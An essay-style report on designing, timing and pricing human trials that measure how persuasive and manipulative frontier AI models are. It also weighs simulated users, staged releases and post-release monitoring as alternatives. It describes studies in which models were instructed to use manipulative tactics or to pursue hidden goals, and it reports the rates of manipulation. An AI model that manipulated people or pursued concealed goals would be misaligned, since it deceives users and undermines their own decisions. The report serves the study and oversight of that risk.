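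Kowal and colleagues think Gemini 3 Pro is probably more persuasive than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google found no significant difference. On one measure, the average odds of a change in belief more than doubled, but the error bars are so wide that this is only weak evidence of an increase.

For such cases, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead. Researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether the true difference is smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues also want 95 percent power instead of the usual 80, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If about 40 percent of people sign a petition after talking to either of two equally persuasive models, showing that the rates are within 5 points of each other would take about 2,500 people per model. Google's November 2025 trial had at most 421.

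A large enough trial can therefore rule out a big average effect for the people, subject and instructions it tested, but not a strong effect on a small minority or one that takes months to develop. A positive result can show that a model substantially changes beliefs or behavior in one context, and a more skillful misuser could probably produce a larger effect. But it can't show that the model has reached the whole threshold, which also requires severe harm and so depends on how many people a misuser can reach.

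### A trial closer to the threshold

A better trial would involve a real decision in one of the high-stakes contexts that the framework mentions but does not specify. Participants could search the web, would talk to the model several times over a month, and would report their views again some weeks after the last conversation. One comparison group would talk to a model about something neutral, and another would talk to a skilled person. The researchers would use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, find the most effective instructions in a pilot study, and test them on new participants.

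Researchers could raise the stakes gradually. In the first petition experiment, a conversation increased donations by £0.08 on average, and by £0.12 when participants had a larger bonus of £2 to £4. A new trial could increase the sum at stake in steps to perhaps £50, which most people would be sorry to lose but could afford. If the model's advantage persisted as the sum grew, results from small bonuses would be a more credible guide to what happens with people's savings, whereas they would be a poor guide if it disappeared. As a formal standard for such substitutes, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that a safe task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks before anyone uses it to predict results on a dangerous one.

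Studying vulnerable people is harder, but researchers could give the model a goal that would benefit the participants. For example, it could try to persuade isolated older people to book an overdue medical check-up, which is a real decision that takes some effort. People may resist harmful advice more strongly than good advice, so the trial would probably overstate the danger to that group. It would still show whether the group is much easier to influence than the general public, which current trials can't do.

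## Cost, timing and the alternatives to a trial before release

A trial that follows people for a month and checks their views again some weeks later takes at least two months, not counting preparation. Google published safety results for new Gemini models every month from July to October 2026. Releases would have to slow down if each one had to wait for such a trial. A single-session trial, like the one Google ran on Gemini 3 Pro, is much easier to fit into that schedule.

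### The steps of a trial

Much of the work happens before anyone takes part. Researchers choose the topics, write the cards and the model's instructions, and decide how to measure a change of mind. An ethics committee then reviews the plan. Google DeepMind uses an internal committee chaired by independent academics. Engineers set up a website that assigns participants at random, connects some of them to the model and records their answers. After a small pilot, the researchers recruit participants, run the sessions and analyze the results.

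Building the website can be the slowest part of a trial. Akbulut and colleagues used a free platform, Deliberate Lab, which Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) describe in *Deliberate Lab*. A psychology student who ran an election experiment on it with 1,000 people said building the task elsewhere would have taken "two to three months, at least". That experiment needed groups of four people online at the same time, so a one-to-one chat should be simpler to build.

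The platform estimate below comes from that student. The others are rough guesses for an experienced team running a single-session trial of about 600 people.

| Step | First trial | Repeat with a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 4–8 weeks | 1–3 days |
| Ethics review | 2–6 weeks | 0–5 days |
| Platform | 8–13 weeks from scratch | 1–2 days |
| Pilot | 1–2 weeks | 1–3 days |
| Recruitment and sessions | 1–2 weeks | 2–7 days |
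| Analysis | 2–4 weeks | 2–5 days |
| Debriefing | Within the session | Within the session |
| Total, one step after another | 18–35 weeks | 7–25 days |

A first trial could take four to eight months, while a repeat takes one to four weeks. The repeat is quick only if the ethics committee accepts a new model as a minor change to a plan it has already approved.

A developer starting today wouldn't need the full four to eight months. Existing software removes most of the platform work, and King says Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to run studies using its method. Reuse is already common on Deliberate Lab, where 160 of the 597 experiments created in a year began as copies of earlier ones.

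### What participants cost

Participant payments are easier to estimate. Prolific recommends paying at least $12 an hour and charges companies an additional 42.857 percent of everything participants receive, including bonuses (*What is your pricing?*). Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) paid more, at $20 an hour, for conversations of 10 to 20 minutes in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, a study of how humanlike people find chatbots.

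A persuasion trial also needs time for ratings, questions and the debriefing, so 30 minutes is a reasonable guess for the whole session. If everyone also receives the $3 bonus from the American policy trials, a trial of 610 people at $20 an hour costs:

610 × (0.5 × $20 + $3) × 1.42857 ≈ $11,300

| Session and hourly pay, plus a $3 bonus | 610 people | 10,101 people |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes at $12 | $7,800 | $130,000 |
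| 30 minutes at $20 | $11,300 | $188,000 |
| 60 minutes at $20 | $20,000 | $332,000 |

The figures for 10,101 people, the number in Google DeepMind's nine published trials, are probably a little high because some participants had smaller bonuses. In India, for example, the policy bonus was 180 rupees, or about $2. None of the figures includes tax on Prolific's fee.

Salaries probably cost more than participants do. The paper on the nine trials has twelve authors, and its acknowledgements list another fifteen people who helped to collect data in India. Even so, the total cost is small for a company that can afford to develop a frontier model.

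Improving the trial wouldn't change this by much. Raising the bonus to $50, so that participants had something to lose, would bring the cost of the 610-person trial to about $52,000. Showing that two models are equally persuasive to within 5 percentage points would take about 5,000 people and cost about $93,000.

For a large developer, time is therefore a tighter limit than money. Such a developer can spend more to recruit participants faster, but it can't shorten a one-month follow-up. For a university or a small nonprofit, money may well be the tighter limit.

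### A model that keeps changing

Even a quick trial has to test a particular version of the model, and developers keep changing it until shortly before release. The last stages of training affect how much the model writes, what it refuses and how it argues. These changes can greatly affect how persuasive it is, as the political trials of 2025 showed with two versions of GPT-4o.

A trial of an early version may produce misleading results about the final one. But if researchers wait for the final version and the result is bad, the company will have to postpone the release to add safeguards. The best time for a trial is probably a few weeks before the planned release date, with a repeat if the model changes substantially afterwards.

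Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro, which shows that a trial can be repeated. Repeating one would also be affordable, since three trials with 210 people talking to the model and 190 reading cards would cost about $22,000 at the middle rate in the table. Each trial needs its own group of people reading cards, because people who signed up a month earlier may differ from the new participants or may have answered before a relevant news event.

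When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it said that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it could release them more often. It concluded that it needed "scalable" evaluations, meaning automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases.

This is a good reason not to require a new human trial for every minor update, but it doesn't justify doing without trials altogether. OpenAI also wants periodic deep dives to check whether the automated tests are right, and a persuasion trial could be one of them. Without such a trial, OpenAI can't know whether a quick automated test of persuasion measures any actual effect on people.

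Commercial pressure can leave even less time than frequent releases do. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days for some safety evaluations, down from months previously. A repeat trial that takes one to four weeks wouldn't fit into a few days. But the company sets its own schedule, and a team that knew the date in advance could have the participants and the analysis ready.

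### Slow trials in biology

Developers do accept slow human trials when assessing the risk of biological weapons. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered early results from a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory work related to a biological threat, some with help from language models and others with only the internet. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, coordinated and partly funded it.

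The trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the model Google was about to release. Google still called the results "a useful signal", because written tests can't show whether a novice can turn a model's advice into physical work.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This may be the finished version of the trial that Google cited, since both tested novices with models from about the same period. Gemini 3 Pro had been on the market for about three months when the paper appeared.

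Neither delay nor expense explains why most developers don't run persuasion trials. Each participant needs only a web browser and half an hour, without the equipment, materials and supervision that a laboratory trial requires.

One difference between persuasion and biological risks is severity. Developers broadly agree that a biological weapon could kill thousands of people, but OpenAI doesn't accept that persuasion meets its definition of severe harm. If OpenAI is right, even a cheap trial may not be worth including in a framework about catastrophes.

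Persuasion results are also harder for a company to use. If novices with a model do no better than novices without one, the company has a simple argument that the model adds little danger. But persuasion trials nearly always find some effect, so the company has to decide how large an effect is too large and defend that decision. It may reasonably doubt that anyone knows what the threshold should be. It may also prefer not to publish a number that critics can quote.

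The biology trial is a good example of how to share the work. Several developers could pay for one large persuasion trial each year and use it to check their own faster tests. The Frontier Model Forum would be an obvious organizer, as King says Google DeepMind will take its feedback on manipulation research. The results would always be about slightly old models, as they are in biology, but this is a bigger drawback for persuasion because a change in training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger.

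### Simulated users

The fastest substitute is to have a second language model play the person. Google uses this method to count manipulative tactics, following a design that Ibrahim and colleagues used to measure how often models behave as if they were human, for example by claiming to have feelings.

In that study, a simulated user held 960 five-turn conversations with each tested model, and three other models labeled the replies. Ibrahim and colleagues designed this automated part so that anyone could repeat it for each new model, and they checked the method once with 1,101 real participants. People who talked to a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that scored high on the test rated it 4 out of 5 for seeming human, compared with 3.25 for a version that scored low.

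This arrangement appeals to developers because they run the slow human study once and then rely on the quick test. But the check covered whether a chatbot seems human, not whether it changes anyone's mind. It also compared two versions of one model given deliberately opposite instructions, which are much easier to tell apart than two ordinary releases.

For manipulation, the closest evidence comes from Akbulut and colleagues, who counted tactics in conversations with both real and simulated people.

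| Instructions to the model | Replies with a manipulative tactic, real participants | Replies with a manipulative tactic, simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue a hidden goal without deceiving | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulation ranked the two sets of instructions correctly but overestimated both rates by more than a factor of two. A developer could use it to notice that a new model manipulates more than the last one, but not to estimate how often real users would encounter manipulation.

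Simulated users are even less suitable for measuring whether persuasion succeeds. Akbulut and colleagues told some of theirs to accept the model's advice readily and others to resist it. This is a sensible way to produce varied conversations, but when a simulated user gives in, the result partly reflects its instructions. Leaving those instructions out wouldn't solve the problem, because the user's responses would then depend on its own training, which generally makes chatbots agreeable.

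Simulated users may be least reliable for the people who most need protection. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a paper on evaluating such simulations, cites a warning by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) that language models can misrepresent social groups and make their members seem too much alike. A simulation with that flaw could miss a small minority who are very easy to manipulate.

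Researchers could check the simulations fairly easily by giving simulated users the same starting opinions as the participants in a finished trial, letting them talk to the same models, and comparing the predicted changes in opinion with the real ones. A simulation would be a useful screening test if it correctly ranked ten models by how much they persuaded people. Matching only the average change would not be enough, because the simulation might still miss an unusually persuasive model.

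Simulations are already useful for preparing a trial. Qian and colleagues describe researchers using AI participants for cheap practice runs before they recruit anyone. Developers can also use a simulated user to test instructions that would be too harsh for a real one, then choose which of the milder versions to try on people.

### Reusing results, sharing trials and releasing in stages

Google DeepMind already relies on earlier trials for some of its smaller models, but its general tests may not show when an old result no longer applies.

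OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a new assessment if a major new feature makes the existing one "no longer reasonably applicable", even if the model is the same. For persuasion, such features might include a realistic voice, a memory of past conversations, or the ability to send messages without being asked. A developer could extend this rule to cover changes in training methods and add a time limit, so that no result is used for more than six months. Two trials a year of the size Google used would cost less than $25,000 in participant payments.

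Governments could also run trials, as the UK's AI Security Institute helped to do in 2025. Testing many models with the same method shows whether one company's model is unusually persuasive, which companies can't learn from separate trials reported in different model cards. An outside organization also has less reason to choose a comparison that makes the model look good.

Trials run by outside groups have the same timing problem. Independent researchers usually study models that are already public, and their papers appear months later. To affect a release, a government institute would need early access to the model, a trial ready to start, and the developer's agreement in advance on what result would delay the launch.

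A staged release could give the developer time to run a trial. The developer would first give the model to a small group of customers, run the trial over the following weeks, and release the model to everyone only after seeing the result. It could also randomly assign consenting users to the new model or the old one, then survey both groups about their opinions. This would measure influence in ordinary use better than a trial with paid participants.

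A staged release would reveal little about misuse, because a group planning to manipulate people would be unlikely to join an early test, or would behave well until the wider release. Developers also can't stage the release of a model whose weights they publish, because nobody can take the copies back.

### Monitoring after release

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI favors monitoring for manipulation, with methods that include automated classifiers, human review and investigations. It may also learn of a problem from users, employees, regulators or the press.

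The company's threat reports describe groups of accounts it has banned, what they produced with its models, and how widely the material seems to have spread. The first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, covered five campaigns and rated none of them above the second level on a six-level scale of impact. The reports provide valuable evidence that no trial can supply about who is trying to misuse the models, what methods they choose, and whether they are finding an audience. They also cover fake articles and social media posts, which Google's trials leave out.

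But the threat reports can't measure changed beliefs. Investigators can count views and replies, but thousands of replies may come from angry readers who weren't persuaded, and people who were persuaded may never reply. Even if OpenAI has the full record of a manipulative chatbot's conversations, a user who writes "you've convinced me" may only want to end the conversation. OpenAI also doesn't know what the users thought beforehand or what they would have thought without the chatbot.

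The reports also cover only the campaigns that OpenAI has found. A skillful operation could stay hidden for a long time, and one that runs an open model leaves no records with OpenAI. A low count is therefore reassuring only if the monitoring is good at finding campaigns. OpenAI could test this by having a team run harmless imitation campaigns and counting how many its investigators catch.

Monitoring and trials would be most useful together. Suppose investigators discovered that a chatbot had argued with 200,000 people about a vaccine. They might have its exact instructions, but they couldn't tell whether it had changed 200 minds or 20,000. Researchers could test the same model with the same instructions in a trial, replacing the vaccine with a harmless topic, and have a rough estimate within a few weeks.
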